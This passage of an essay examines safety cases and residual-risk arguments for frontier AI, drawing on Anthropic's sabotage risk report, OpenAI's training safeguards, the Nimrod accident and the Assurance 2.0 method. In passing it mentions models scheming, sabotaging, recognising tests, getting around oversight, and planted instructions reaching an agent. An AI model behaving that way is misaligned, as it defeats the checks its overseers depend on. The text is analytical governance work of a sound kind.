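Real developers publish arguments about residual risk, mostly without a numerical total. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out deliberate harm by people, much as the RobotCorp case separates scheming from malice. To estimate the risk of the whole deployment, a reader needs both kinds of risk measured on the same scale. The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models are mainly evaluation reports, so they serve as evidence for an argument about residual risk.

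Outside review improves a report's argument about the threats it covers. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report in 2025 and broadly agreed that the risk was very low, although it did not accept all the reasoning. Such agreement does not cover threats the report leaves out, so a reviewer's summary should repeat the exclusions along with the verdict.

Words such as "very low" also can't be added up, so it's unclear whether ten very low risks together make a low one. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also show that numbers can mislead. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. A developer without a defensible number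 can at least describe what would count as a very low risk and what evidence would change its mind.

OpenAI's September 2026 paper on safety cases for training covers only reinforcement learning and leaves out both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An ordinary mistake by an internal agent could therefore fall outside the stated scope of both documents.

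In November, OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and external release together. During training it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also trains frontier models without live internet access, which it says reflects the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Stating these assumptions is useful because readers can see what would have to change before the company relaxed the rule. The September paper adds conditions for stopping. For example, it recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and block further progress if that rate exceeds a set threshold.

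OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. For any release, an outside reader would want to know whether these bodies did so and who accepted the remaining risk.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod accident

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that writing a safety case encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. She reasoned that engineers already try to build safe systems, so safety specialists contribute most by trying to show that a system is unsafe.

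Her criticism applies directly to residual risk. The people writing a safety case have usually spent months on it by the time they classify the last doubts. Their employer is waiting to release the product, and calling a doubt "minor" takes much less time than removing it.

Assurance 2.0 answers part of this objection. Bloomfield and Rushby tell developers to deliberately generate doubts about their argument, called defeaters, and an argument with an unanswered defeater no longer counts as valid. Developers can also start from the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute it. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this way of recording defeaters is new and needs further evaluation. Few people seem to rely on the method so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining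 confidence. The method also can't stop developers from choosing weak defeaters, so someone with no stake in the release should propose some of them and approve the classification of those that remain.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably met a hot air duct. The engineers who completed the aircraft's safety case before the accident had missed this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

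An open hazard has no bound, so nobody could have completed a sum like the hypothetical company's for the Nimrod. Writing the sum out helps because a missing entry is easier to notice in a five-row table than in a long report. The table protects people only if the person who accepts the risk reads it and refuses to sign while an entry is missing.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and more practical, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers of frontier AI read both. Feakins and colleagues also respond to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning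 and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They argue that a good safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made during development, and not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in testing.

This reply is convincing if work on the safety case began early enough to change the design, but much weaker if the team started after the company had announced a release date.

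Barrett and colleagues' question about narrowing the system boundary comes from a list of warning signs. The list also includes doubts that authors admit in one place and ignore in the conclusion, and dissenting experts whose views are dropped from the final text. Barrett and colleagues found none of these signs in the RobotCorp case. That verdict seems generous for a case that leaves misuse and mistakes to other documents. But they widened the system boundary in other ways, to include code review and the robots' physical safety limits, and this revealed controls and weaknesses that a case about the model alone would have missed.

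Narrowing the scope of a safety case is legitimate when the deployment is narrowed to match. The hypothetical company can remove planted instructions from the sum if it stops its agent from reading anything an outsider could have written. If it only declares them the security team's responsibility, its total falls from 19.3 to 17.3 even though customers face the same attacks. A reviewer can check for this by asking the security team for its own figure and adding it back to the total.
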